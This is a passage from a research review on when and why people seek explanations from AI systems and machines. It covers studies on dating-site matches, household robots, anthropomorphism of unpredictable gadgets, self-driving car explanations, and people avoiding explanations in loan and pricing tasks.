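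The group with ten matches is the most useful for testing the surprise account, because these participants should have been content if people wanted explanations only when a system let them down. Yuan Sun, the lead author, says in the press release that the team expected them to be content, but "They were curious." Her co-author S. Shyam Sundar suggests that users who get too many matches might worry that their criteria are too broad.

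However, higher trust after an explanation doesn't show that people wanted one. The researchers decided who would get an explanation, and a person may trust a site more after reading one she would never have asked for. Requests for explanations would be better evidence of curiosity. Penn State reports that participants could ask for more information about their results, but not how many did, so the published findings on trust and understanding are based on ratings.

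Joseph Walther, another co-author, suggests that people might question a machine more readily than a person. He says that asking someone why they behaved oddly can be intrusive and awkward, whereas "we're unafraid to ask the intelligent machine for an explanation". This is plausible, but the experiment had no human matchmaker to compare with the site.

### A robot at the dishwasher

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 students, researchers and faculty members from several academic institutions to measure directly the wish for an explanation from household robots. Participants saw a picture of a robot in a kitchen and read about tasks in which it did something unexpected. In the paper's opening example, a user tells the robot to put the dirty cups in the dishwasher. The table with the cups is nearer, but the robot goes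 to the dishwasher first and opens it.

Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like the robot to explain itself. They gave 120 answers between them. In a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a "yes" change with the rating, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Together with the regression's intercept, this gives

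odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.30^surprise

Wang and colleagues describe participants as more than three times as likely to want an explanation for each extra point, but this treats odds as if they were probabilities. If the ratings went into the regression as the numbers 1 to 5, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Surprise rating | Estimated probability of wanting an explanation |
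|---|---|
| 1 (not at all surprised) | 42% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 5 (extremely surprised) | 99% |

Moving from 2 to 3 therefore makes a "yes" about a quarter more likely. The table suggests that about four in ten people would want an explanation even if the robot had not surprised them at all. That estimate is rough because every scene described an action the researchers thought people would probably find unexpected.

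The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because the reported regression seems to treat the 120 answers as independent. Each person answered about several scenes, and someone who likes explanations will tend to say yes to all of them. Saying yes also took no effort, and no participant was dealing with a real robot that was delaying the washing-up.

The same participants rated how useful different explanations were, from 1 to 5. Explanations that named only the robot's action averaged 1.53, and those that named only its overall goal averaged 1.59. Explanations that gave the circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38. In the cups example, such a circumstance might be that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full. These ratings fit Spillner and colleagues' argument, because the user already knows that the robot is loading the dishwasher and needs to know why it didn't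 start at the table.

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into a rule for robots. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a user would expect next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains that action and adds it. It would explain once why it opens the dishwasher before fetching the cups, and afterwards treat this order as expected. A user who had forgotten the explanation, or never accepted it, would have to ask.

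### What people ask for when a classifier surprises them

People may want different kinds of explanation depending on whether the output surprised them. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, showed participants scenarios with a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. One group chose their preferred explanation from a list, and the other described what they wanted in their own words.

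When the classifier's output was what participants expected, most did not want an explanation. Those who did mostly wanted to know which features of the text had led to the category. Riveiro and Thill call this kind of feature attribution a factual explanation.

Participants agreed less about unexpected outputs. Their choices from the list were divided, while their free-text answers leaned slightly towards a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the classifier's inner workings led to the output. Riveiro and Thill conclude that the way researchers ask affects the answers they get. A list can offer people an explanation they would not have thought of, or leave out the one they had in mind.

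The lean towards mechanisms contrasts with Spillner and colleagues' view that explanations of a model's inner workings often don't suit non-experts. The preference may depend on what people think has happened. A user who suspects the classifier is broken has a reason to ask how it works, whereas the owner of the robot with the cake may assume the robot had a sensible reason. Dennett's distinction between the design stance and the intentional stance would predict this difference. However, the study did not test this explanation, and participants only stated preferences about described scenarios.

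### Questions without surprise and errors without questions

Surprise can't be necessary for wanting an explanation, since a minority of the participants with the text classifier wanted one for an output they had expected. The EUCA project, published in 2021, suggests some reasons. Weina Jin and colleagues worked with 32 laypeople to sketch explanations for AI systems used in four kinds of decision. The participants wanted explanations to check a system for bias or learn from it, as well as to make sense of unexpected predictions. A trainee doctor who agrees with a program's diagnosis may still ask how it got there so that she can make the next one herself, which Liquin and Lombrozo would describe as looking ahead.

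People can also fail to be surprised when surprise would be useful. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle and the user does not know the right one, she has no reason to ask about it. A related problem appeared in 2018, when Sean Penney and colleagues studied how experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft assessed an agent playing it. The players had so much to follow that they missed some events that were important to them, and they could hardly ask about actions they had not seen.

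People can also overlook how little they know. Liquin and Lombrozo cite research by Rozenblit and Keil, whose participants greatly overestimated how well they understood things like zippers and helicopters, and lowered their estimates after trying to explain them. Similarly, a user who thinks she knows how a chatbot works may not be curious about it, even if she is wrong. Asking her to explain an output herself might therefore make her more curious than telling her that the system is complicated.

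The experiments with AI systems mostly avoid this problem. The dating site told participants that two matches were fewer than usual, and the robot survey described actions that the researchers had chosen as likely to surprise people. The results therefore concern people whose attention the researchers had already drawn to something odd. In ordinary use, some people won't notice odd behaviour, and others will notice it but decide not to ask for an explanation even when one is available.

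An explanation can sometimes make people question an output that had not surprised them. Hunsicker, a researcher at Saarland University, suggests that explanations of individual outputs may help decision-makers notice that an output is inaccurate. Suppose a lender's software rejects an application and the loan officer sees nothing odd. If the screen also shows that the software used an income of $4,000, and she remembers $40,000 on the form, she now has a reason to ask why the figures differ. If the software had shown explanations only after an output surprised her, the error would have remained.

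## The causes people supply when none is given

Most software doesn't display an explanation as the loan officer's screen does, so someone who notices odd behaviour has to think of a cause herself or do without one. Her guess may be a functional explanation or an intentional one. If she goes on applying it to what the system does next, it becomes a folk theory, an informal account of how the system works that guides how she treats it.

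Experimental results seem to conflict on how often people explain a machine's unexplained behaviour by attributing a mind to it. People tend to rate a machine as having more of a mind when researchers make it less predictable. But people who explain a puzzling machine in their own words sometimes don't mention beliefs or desires.

### A phone app that does card tricks

In the MagicApp experiment, 21 technology students watched two card tricks that a phone app seemed to perform and tried to explain them. Magic tricks are useful for studying how people supply missing causes, because a good trick hides its cause while making it obvious that there is one.

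Of the students' 42 explanations, 32 were incomplete causal stories, eight explained nothing, and two refuted themselves. An incomplete story names a cause but leaves out part of how it led to the effect. In a hypothetical example, someone who kept their card face down says "the camera saw my card" without explaining how it could. The students therefore mostly preferred an incomplete story to none.

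The experiment also distinguished concordant accounts, which fit what the app claimed to be doing, from revelatory ones, which uncover something hidden behind the claim. People gave more revelatory accounts when the app made the more implausible of its two claims. This makes sense, because people who can't believe an app's claim about itself can't use it as the start of an explanation and have to look elsewhere.

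None of the 42 explanations used beliefs or desires, even though the students rated the app as human-like. The experiment was small, and technology students may be more likely than most people to think about sensors and software. But the same students gave both the ratings and the explanations, so the mismatch can't be due to a difference between two groups of participants.

### Unpredictable gadgets

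The best-known evidence that unpredictability makes people see minds predates modern chatbots. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the idea that people anthropomorphise things partly to understand, predict and control them. By anthropomorphism they mean attributing a humanlike mind to something that isn't human. Saying that a computer has intentions counts, but calling it sluggish doesn't, because sluggishness is not a distinctively human mental capacity.

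People may attribute motives to a machine because they know a great deal about themselves and other people, and can easily apply that knowledge to something unfamiliar. Treating the machine as an agent with motives also gives some order to behaviour that looks chaotic. If so, people should do this more when a machine is hard to predict.

Some earlier experiments had similar results. In one, people who had no control over a set of moving marbles described them in more intentional terms than people who could control them. In another, participants rated an unpredictable dog as more humanlike than a predictable one. However, the dogs may have differed in other ways, and people who lacked control of the marbles may have had more to say about them.

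Waytz and colleagues first asked 49 undergraduates how often their computer or its software gave them trouble and how far it appeared to have "a mind of its own". Students who reported more trouble tended to see more of a mind in the computer (r = 0.52). Another 63 students rated how far their computer behaved as if it had its own beliefs and desires. The correlation with trouble was weaker (r = 0.34), but with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

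These correlations don't show that the trouble caused the impression. People who know little about computers might have more problems with them and also be more inclined to see them as having minds. The researchers ran an experiment in which 32 people read about 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable description, owners could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable description, it did one or the other. Each participant read predictable descriptions of half the gadgets and unpredictable descriptions of the rest, and a second group got the reverse, so differences between the gadgets could not explain the result.

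Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, the extent to which each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The average was 2.02 for the unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for the predictable ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so the higher ratings did not come from a generally better impression.

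But the descriptions differed in more than predictability. The predictable Clocky does what its owner has programmed it to do, whereas the unpredictable one has no stated cause for its behaviour. The same was true of the gadgets in general, because the researchers made them predictable by putting them under the user's control. Participants may have seen more of a mind in the unpredictable versions because they couldn't tell what the gadget would do, or because nobody else was in charge of it. The second possibility is at least as relevant to unexplained behaviour, because it suggests that people are less likely to infer a mind when they have an ordinary cause.

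The researchers also considered whether people think of humans as unpredictable, so that the word "unpredictable" might bring humans to mind without any wish to understand the gadget. They asked 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement. But when asked which behaviour in a device would remind people most of a human, 17 chose unpredictable, 15 chose predictable and seven chose neither. These answers give little support to the idea that the word alone produced the effect.

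### A mind of its own

Saying that a printer has a mind of its own may mean only that it doesn't do what you tell it. People can say this, and even shout at the printer, without believing that it thinks. Waytz and colleagues cite research in which 79% of people scolded their computers and 73% cursed them when the machines didn't work as they wanted. If participants used the phrase this way, the finding partly reflects how people describe unpredictable gadgets, rather than a belief that the gadgets have minds.

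The researchers tried to rule out figurative answers. They told participants in the gadget experiment to take the questions literally, then repeated the experiment with 23 people in a brain scanner. These participants studied 32 gadgets and passed a quiz on which were predictable. In the scanner, they rated how much each one had a mind of its own. The only region significantly more active for the unpredictable gadgets was in and around the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that is often active when people think about other people's minds. Areas that earlier studies had linked to seeing living movement, or to processing unpredictability, showed no such difference.

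The scans are suggestive, but Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that the same region is also active in other tasks, including processing rewards and prediction errors. They therefore looked at which other regions' activity rose and fell with it, and found a network resembling one involved in thinking about minds. That network overlaps with one that is active when people are at rest. Participants were also answering a question about minds the whole time. Even if the scans show that they took the question more seriously for the unpredictable gadgets, they can't show that anyone would have thought about a gadget's mind without being asked.

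In the next experiment, 55 visitors to a science museum in Chicago each typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of the robot Asimo. The answers came in random order and did not depend on the questions. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes, while others got eight of one answer and two of the other. Someone who always guessed the more common answer would have been right eight times out of ten in the second group, but only five times in the first.

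The table compares the three experiments. Because the scales differ, the last column shows how far up the scale each average was:

position = (average − 1) ÷ (top of scale − 1)

| Experiment by Waytz and colleagues | Version | Average rating of mind | Position on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets, on paper (1 to 7) | predictable | 1.69 | 12% |
| | unpredictable | 2.02 | 17% |
| Gadgets, in the scanner (1 to 5) | predictable | 1.58 | 15% |
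| | unpredictable | 2.73 | 43% |
| Asimo (1 to 5) | mostly "no" | 1.26 | 7% |
| | mostly "yes" | 1.57 | 14% |
| | half and half | 1.87 | 22% |

The unpredictable version scored highest each time, but only the people in the scanner rated it high on the scale. They answered only the question about "a mind of its own", whereas the other two averages also include consciousness, emotions and similar items. The idiom may explain some of the difference. The quiz made participants memorise which gadgets were unpredictable just before they rated them, and the coloured backgrounds reminded them which kind they were looking at, so both may also have contributed.

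The Asimo robot that gave equal numbers of yes and no answers scored reliably higher than the one that mostly said no, but not reliably higher than the one that mostly said yes. Visitors had also found the robot that mostly said yes less predictable than the one that mostly said no, although the two robots' answers were equally lopsided. Waytz and colleagues suggest that "no" may more often have been the right answer to the questions those visitors asked. If so, visitors judged predictability partly by whether the answers made sense. Chatbot users probably do this too, since they have no list of possible replies and mainly notice when a reply doesn't fit what they asked.

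Visitors' sense of understanding Asimo's thought process did not differ between the three versions, and was almost unrelated to how predictable they found Asimo. This fits poorly with the theory that people see minds in things in order to understand them. The researchers suggest that some visitors may have thought the question was about the software's programming.

Two further studies tested the theory more directly. In one, giving people an incentive to predict an agent's behaviour accurately increased anthropomorphism. In the other, anthropomorphising something made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. A user who decides that a chatbot is sulking, for example, may feel she understands its short replies even if the real cause is that someone at the company changed a length setting. That feeling could also make her less likely to look for the setting.

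### Expecting to meet the robot

In *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior*, Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011) varied how predictable a robot was and whether people expected to interact with it. Expecting to interact with the unpredictable robot made people anthropomorphise and accept it more.

This fits the idea that people see minds in things they need to predict, since a robot's habits matter more to someone about to deal with it. The increase in acceptance is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. Waytz and colleagues' participants found unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, and the museum visitors liked all three versions of Asimo about equally. So people who see a mind in a machine don't reliably like it more.

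Both teams asked people to rate how much of a mind a machine has, and showed that unpredictability raises those ratings. This does not show that people explain what the machine did by assuming it has a mind.

### Explaining what a car did

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people in the United States short animated videos of traffic from above. Each person watched seven of 14 scenarios, learned where a blue car was heading, and explained its behaviour in writing. In one scenario, a ball rolls onto the road from behind a truck and the car brakes sharply before a child appears. In another, the car turns right at a corner where a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians.

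Participants answered four questions about each video, one for each type of account that the researchers wanted to compare:

- *Descriptive*: describe what the car did.
- *Teleological*: explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal. Teleological means by reference to a purpose.
- *Mechanistic*: explain how the situation influenced it.
- *Counterfactual*: describe changes to the scenario that would make it act differently.

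The descriptive question is the most revealing because people were not asked for a cause. Even so, 138 of the 361 descriptions (38%) contained a phrase that the researchers took as a sign of purpose. One person wrote that the car "waited at the crossing for pedestrians to cross". Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people naturally tend to take Dennett's intentional stance.

A count of phrases can't support a conclusion that strong. The most common phrase on the researchers' list was "wait to", and the list also included "need to" and "have to", which can describe a constraint as well as a purpose. Participants already knew where the car was going. They could also answer the four questions in any order, so they had probably seen the question that mentions a goal before they finished the description.

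Purpose is also broader than belief and desire. The researchers count an explanation as teleological if it refers to a function, so they would include "traffic lights are there to prevent accidents". Someone who writes that a car stopped to let people cross may be giving an intentional explanation, that the car wanted to be considerate, or a functional one, that its engineers built it to stop for pedestrians.

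Of the 986 answers to the other three questions, 719 (73%) contained at least two types of explanation, according to ratings by a second group. For example, a person might write that the car saw the crossing (an influence on it) and stopped to let people over (a purpose). People had the most trouble with the counterfactual question. In the scenarios where the car slowed for a sharp bend or braked to merge behind a truck, some struggled to think of any change that would have made it act differently.

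### Which explanations people liked

The 382 people in the second group each watched one of the videos and rated 13 of the explanations written for it on how satisfying, complete and detailed they were. The researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score.

Answers to the teleological question, which mentioned the car's goal, scored about the same as answers to the mechanistic question, which asked what had influenced the car. Both scored slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual question. Raters also judged how far each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this judgement predicted quality better than the number of causes, references to other road users, or references to the road layout and traffic laws. This preference for purpose held even for answers to the mechanistic and counterfactual questions.

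An explanation that the car at the pedestrian crossing had acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5 with raters. Another answer to the same question, "It just followed the directions", scored 2.06. But an answer to the mechanistic question that described the waiting pedestrians and the tight right turn scored 4.78. Raters also preferred longer explanations in general, so a short statement of purpose would not necessarily score higher than a detailed account of the circumstances.

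The same people rated purpose and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have given it high marks for everything, including how well it dealt with the car's goals. To separate purpose from quality, researchers could add a purpose to some explanations, leave it out of others, and ask different people to rate them.

The team also told half of the people who wrote explanations that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half only that it was a car. The two groups' explanations did not differ reliably in quality or in how much purpose the raters saw in them. The data were about 50 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. This suggests that people describe an automated driver much as they would a human one. However, the raters' questions referred to a self-driving car, so the study compared how people write about the two kinds of driver but did not test whether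 readers prefer different explanations for each.

De Graaf and Malle (2019) found that people explained robots' behaviour with the same conceptual tools they use for human behaviour, including mental states, but applied some of those tools at different rates.

### What might reconcile the findings

The technology students explained a human-like app's behaviour without attributing any beliefs or desires to it, while people watching a car readily wrote about its purposes. The studies differ in so many ways that it is unclear which difference explains the contrast, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

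People's answers depend on what researchers ask. A rating scale about minds introduces the idea of a mind to people who might not have thought of it, while a request for an explanation makes them say what happened. The MagicApp students responded differently on the scale than in their own words. Small changes in a request for an explanation also affect the answers. When Gyevnar and colleagues asked why the car took its actions to reach its goal, people referred more to purpose than when they were asked how the situation had influenced the car.

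Saying that something has a mind is also less informative than explaining its behaviour by its mental states. To explain a computer crash this way, a person would have to say what the computer wanted, and there is seldom a good candidate. The car's behaviour is easier to explain. An observer who thinks it is waiting for pedestrians to cross can predict that it will move off when they have crossed, whereas thinking that a computer has a mind of its own doesn't help her predict what it will do next. This could explain why unpredictability raises ratings of mind without leading people to write intentional explanations.

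For the same reason, people's explanations should depend on whether the behaviour looks goal-directed or like a malfunction. All 14 driving scenarios showed a car doing something sensible, and Gyevnar and colleagues chose scenes simple enough for people to work out the reason. Participants may not have known what the car's software was doing, but they could see the ball or the pedestrians. Their explanations are therefore better evidence of how people interpret competent behaviour than of how they interpret behaviour that puzzles them.

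Malfunctions, particularly harmful ones, can still make people think of agents. Waytz and colleagues cite experiments by Morewedge in which people were more likely to attribute an event to an intentional agent if it was negative or unexpected. Someone who loses a day's work to a crash may blame the computer, but could also blame a hacker or the company that wrote the software. A questionnaire only about the computer's mind would miss the last two explanations.

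The kind of system affects which ideas come to mind. Waytz and colleagues qualify their theory by adding that if something brings to mind a more suitable concept than a human being, people may use that concept to make sense of it. People know that card tricks have hidden methods, so someone who can't explain a trick can still say what sort of explanation it must have. A self-driving car in traffic, by contrast, resembles a car with a driver, and people have spent years reading drivers' intentions from the way cars move.

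Gyevnar and colleagues describe another such contrast. In earlier research by Celar and Byrne, people who judged an algorithm that decided whether someone's blood alcohol was over the legal limit for driving found counterfactual explanations ("if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit") more satisfying than mechanistic ones. In the driving study, counterfactuals did worst. People have little reason to think about the goals of a program that applies a simple threshold, and a change to the input explains its result well. But the two studies also used different materials and kinds of counterfactual, so the difference between the systems may not be the only reason for the reversal.

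Technical training probably also makes some difference. *On seeing human* (2007), by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, proposes that anthropomorphism depends on how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to apply, on the wish to explain and understand, and on the desire for social contact. Someone who knows a lot about phones can draw on that knowledge instead. Similarly, young children treat animals as humanlike until they learn more about them. But the MagicApp students had technical training and still rated the app as human-like, so training may affect the explanations people write more than the impressions they form. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving the same machine to trained and untrained people.

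### From gadgets to chatbots

Chatbots are a less settled case than either the gadgets or the car. Most participants knew Clocky only from a few lines of text, and Asimo could only say yes or no. A chatbot replies in fluent sentences and often says "I", which brings to mind what users know about people before anything odd has happened. Olive, the Woolworths phone assistant, even mentioned its mother to callers, which only a person could truthfully do. The theory in *On seeing human* predicts that people will attribute a mind to such a system more readily than to an alarm clock.

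It also predicts differences between users. Waytz and colleagues cite studies in which lonely people were more inclined to anthropomorphise pets and technological gadgets. Someone who talks to a chatbot for company might therefore read more into an odd reply than someone who gets the same reply while fixing a spreadsheet. The person seeking company also expects to talk to the chatbot again, as the participants in Eyssel and colleagues' experiment expected to meet their robot.

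A user who takes an odd reply as a sign that the chatbot is conscious goes well beyond what most participants in these experiments endorsed. Participants rated the gadgets and Asimo on consciousness, among other items, and even the unpredictable versions averaged less than a quarter of the way up the scale. A few people could still have given high ratings despite the low averages. The participants also spent only a few minutes with a machine, so their ratings may be a poor guide to the views of someone who has spent months with one.

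If she thinks a setting made the chatbot mention goblins, a reply without goblins might change her mind. But if she thinks the chatbot is conscious and playful, she can explain the goblins as a joke and their absence as a change of mood. A folk theory that fits every reply is hard to give up, and it doesn't predict what the chatbot will say. To find out which kind of theory a user holds, researchers could ask her what the chatbot will say next and what reply would show that she was wrong.

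## Whether people ask when an explanation is available

A user with her own theory about why a chatbot mentions goblins may not look for a better one, even if she could get an explanation with one click. Most people say that AI systems should be explainable, but when two experiments offered participants an explanation, only about half took it.

### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 participants in total, of how much people value explainable AI, meaning AI whose decisions "can be explained in non-technical terms". In one study, 170 Americans read about 20 real uses of AI and rated how important it was for each to be explainable, even if it performed accurately, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

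The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole cases, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ reliably between AIs that decided by themselves and AIs that only made recommendations to a person. The average rating was 3.70 in a US sample and 3.68 in a UK sample, each matched to the country's adult population on age, sex and ethnicity.

People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the AI was sharing out something scarce. Most real uses that involve scarcity also involve high stakes, so a further study with 84 people varied the two separately. In one scenario, an AI decides who gets a flu vaccine. High stakes raised ratings of how much people cared about an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised them by 0.49.

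All these questions let people ask for an explainable system without giving anything up, so the researchers gave 112 people a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI to a "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate" one. The average answer was closer to the accurate end, as it was when 1,344 people did a version of the task. High stakes and scarcity had made people value explanations more, but they also moved people further towards accuracy.

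This is consistent, because someone deciding who gets a vaccine in a deadly epidemic has more reason to care about both qualities, and may still care most about getting the decision right. The preference was also modest, averaging only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference in both studies. In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny. Nussberger and colleagues add that defining accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive.

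The researchers collected these answers between 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and deliberately studied attitudes instead of choices. An importance rating of 3.7 therefore doesn't measure how many people would open an explanation if one were available.

### Indifference and avoidance

To gauge how much people wanted an explanation for a failed job application, *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) asked what they would have paid for one. Only 25% would have paid more than 20 Australian dollars for their ideal explanation. The question covered past applications whether or not software had been involved.

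People who offer little or no money for an explanation may still want one badly. One respondent pointed out that people without a job "don't have spare money to find out why they didn't get the job". Another offered nothing because they thought recruiters should be legally obliged to give feedback to anyone who had spent time applying.

People can also decline an explanation even when getting it takes no effort. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies a theory by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein to AI. According to the theory, people consider whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. They are indifferent if they expect nothing from it, and may actively avoid it if they expect it to do harm, for instance by upsetting them.

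Suppose two people use an AI system for financial planning, and neither opens the section on its limitations. One thinks the system usually gets things right, so she sees no point in reading it. The other suspects that reading it would make her anxious about her pension. Their click logs would look the same, but they need different remedies, because a more useful explanation might persuade the first person to read it and make the second more likely to avoid it.

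In a position paper that reports no data, Beretta and Rinzivillo argue that people can also ask for explanations too often. In their example, someone keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome because she believes that understanding the prediction will help her prevent the outcome, but it depends on things she can't control. To distinguish avoiding explanations from being indifferent to them, an experiment has to vary what an explanation might reveal while keeping the effort of reading it the same.

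### Loan officers who preferred not to know

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, did this with real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Online participants acted as loan officers, knowing that their answers might decide whether two real borrowers got a loan. They saw each borrower's profile, including race, gender, employment status and income. An AI model had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. According to Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both.

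Chan also varied how participants earned their bonus. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports that some received a fixed $0.50, while others could earn $1.00, depending on repayment. The second arrangement gave participants the same incentive as the lender.

About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. The two percentages describe different groups of people. In the registered plan, only a quarter of participants could choose whether to see the prediction, and the rest chose only whether to see the explanation.

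Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem reports that the gap in avoiding explanations was 8.8 percentage points. The gap was about 10 points when the experiment drew attention to the explanation as a check on fairness.

A bonus might have this effect by giving participants a reason to avoid the explanation. A participant who earns more if the loans are repaid does best by taking the AI's advice and turning down the high-risk borrower. If she opens the explanation, she may learn that the AI rated this borrower as riskier partly because the borrower is a woman or isn't white. Following the advice would then mean knowingly going along with discrimination. If she doesn't open it, she can follow the advice and tell herself that her decision was about money. Economists call this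 moral wiggle room. A participant with a fixed bonus has less need of it because she loses nothing by approving both loans.

Explanations showing that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally.

Chan planned a control in which participants learned whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even, instead of the borrower's race and gender. With this arbitrary detail, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. The difference therefore seems to have come from what people with a repayment bonus feared they might find out. If they had simply been less willing to spend time reading, they should have skipped the explanations in these versions more often too.

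However, this kind of avoidance accounts for only a small part of the refusals. More than half of participants declined the explanation, and the bonus changed that share by only nine or ten points. Many people with a fixed bonus also declined. Some may have wanted to avoid an unpleasant discovery even without a financial reason, but others may have expected to learn nothing or wanted to finish the survey. With at most a dollar to gain, participants may not have thought the explanation was worth a few minutes of reading. The stakes would be higher for a professional loan officer, who could gain more from an explanation but also lose more if it was awkward.

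Chan also let participants punish other people for their loan decisions by paying one cent for every dollar they removed from a decision-maker's bonus. Altiorem reports that participants took 13.3% of earnings from decision-makers who had a stake in repayment and followed biased advice. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the prediction. Choosing not to know may protect people's opinion of themselves, but it does not protect them from punishment if others find out that they had the choice.

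### What an explanation is worth to someone who knows more

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan and could buy an explanation of the AI's assessment. They named the highest price they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much bought the explanation at the drawn price. Offers didn't affect the price, so participants had no reason to bid less than the explanation was worth to them.

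The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, which most people would have assumed meant a lost job. After making an offer, participants learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. They could then make a new offer.

After participants received the new information, their offers for the explanation fell by 25.6%, the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports. The information should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had reason to distrust the high-risk label if the AI had based it on the gap, and they needed the explanation to find out whether it had.

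An invented example shows how knowing more can make an explanation worth more. Suppose that a lender gains 1 if a borrower repays and loses 4 if the borrower defaults. Her expected gain from making the loan is

expected gain = 1 × (1 − risk) − 4 × risk = 1 − 5 × risk

This is positive only if the risk of default is below 20%, so she should turn down anyone riskier. An AI flags an applicant. The flag is equally likely to be due to an employment gap or something else, and the lender would learn which from an explanation.

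Suppose first that she thinks the applicant was dismissed. She puts the risk at 40% whichever reason the AI had, so she will turn the applicant down regardless, and the explanation is of no use to her.

But if she knows that the gap was harmless, the AI's reason matters. The risk is 10% if the AI flagged the applicant because of the gap, and 40% if it had another reason. Without the explanation, she has to go by the average, 25%. Lending would lose her 0.25 on average, so she declines and gains nothing. With the explanation, she can lend when the gap was the reason, for an expected gain of 0.5, and decline when it wasn't. Each case comes up half the time:

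value of explanation = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25

If she is only fairly sure that the gap was harmless, the explanation may still be worth nothing. Let q be her probability that it was harmless. When the AI's reason was the gap, she now puts the risk at 0.4 − 0.3q, which is below 20% only if q is more than two thirds. Above that point, the explanation is worth 0.75q − 0.5, or 0.10 if she is 80% sure.

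Chan attributes the fall in offers to a failure of contingent reasoning. To value an explanation before seeing it, a person has to imagine each explanation she might get and work out what she would do in each case. It is much easier to hear that the gap was harmless and treat the matter as settled. In the invented example, a lender who stopped there and approved the loan would lose 0.25 on average, because the AI might have flagged the applicant for another reason.

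When Chan guided participants through this reasoning, their offers rose by 23.7%. The guidance may have taught them to work out the explanation's value, or it may have just hinted that the explanation was worth buying. A test that included cases where the explanation was worthless could separate these possibilities, since people who had learned the reasoning would lower their offers in those cases.

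Extra knowledge doesn't always make an explanation more useful. If a wealthy relative had guaranteed the loan, the lender might approve it whatever the AI's reason was. But the mistake Chan describes could easily occur outside lending. An employee who knows that one figure in a spreadsheet is out of date has more reason to ask whether a chatbot's conclusion depends on it, but if she behaves like Chan's participants, she will be less inclined to ask.

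### Asking a person or an AI

The loan officers in Chan's study had no particular reason to find the AI's prediction odd. *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence* (Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) studied recommendations that people were likely to find surprising, and compared human advisers with AI ones.

Smith School of Business's *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 university business students acted as hosts on a site like Airbnb. The students learned that similar homes had rented for between $110 and $170, then chose a price. A human or AI adviser recommended a higher price to some students and a lower price to others, and the students could ask for an explanation before making a final decision.

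Every recommendation would have increased a host's expected revenue, including those to charge less. For example, if a home has a 60% chance of renting at $150 and an 80% chance at $130, lowering the price raises its average revenue from $90 to $104. But the lower price feels like a loss, and students who were advised to charge less were significantly less likely to follow the advice, though they resisted it less if it came from an AI.

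Only half of the students asked for an explanation, whereas surprised people in the household-robot survey readily said they would like one. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if people are more likely to say they want an explanation than to ask for one.

The students were also less likely to ask for an explanation from an AI adviser than from a human one. This goes against Joseph Walther's suggestion, after the dating-site experiment, that people might question a machine more readily because asking a person can be awkward. Jenkin and colleagues think people may see AI advisers as more competent with data but less likely to give an explanation they could understand. Either belief would make asking seem less useful, so the students may have been indifferent to explanations rather than avoiding them.

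Awkwardness could still matter in other settings. Asking a matchmaker why he found you only two dates might be less routine than asking a human adviser how she arrived at a rental price. Many of the students who asked kept their original price, and overall, asking had little effect on whether people followed the advice.

### Explaining the suggestion instead of solving the puzzle

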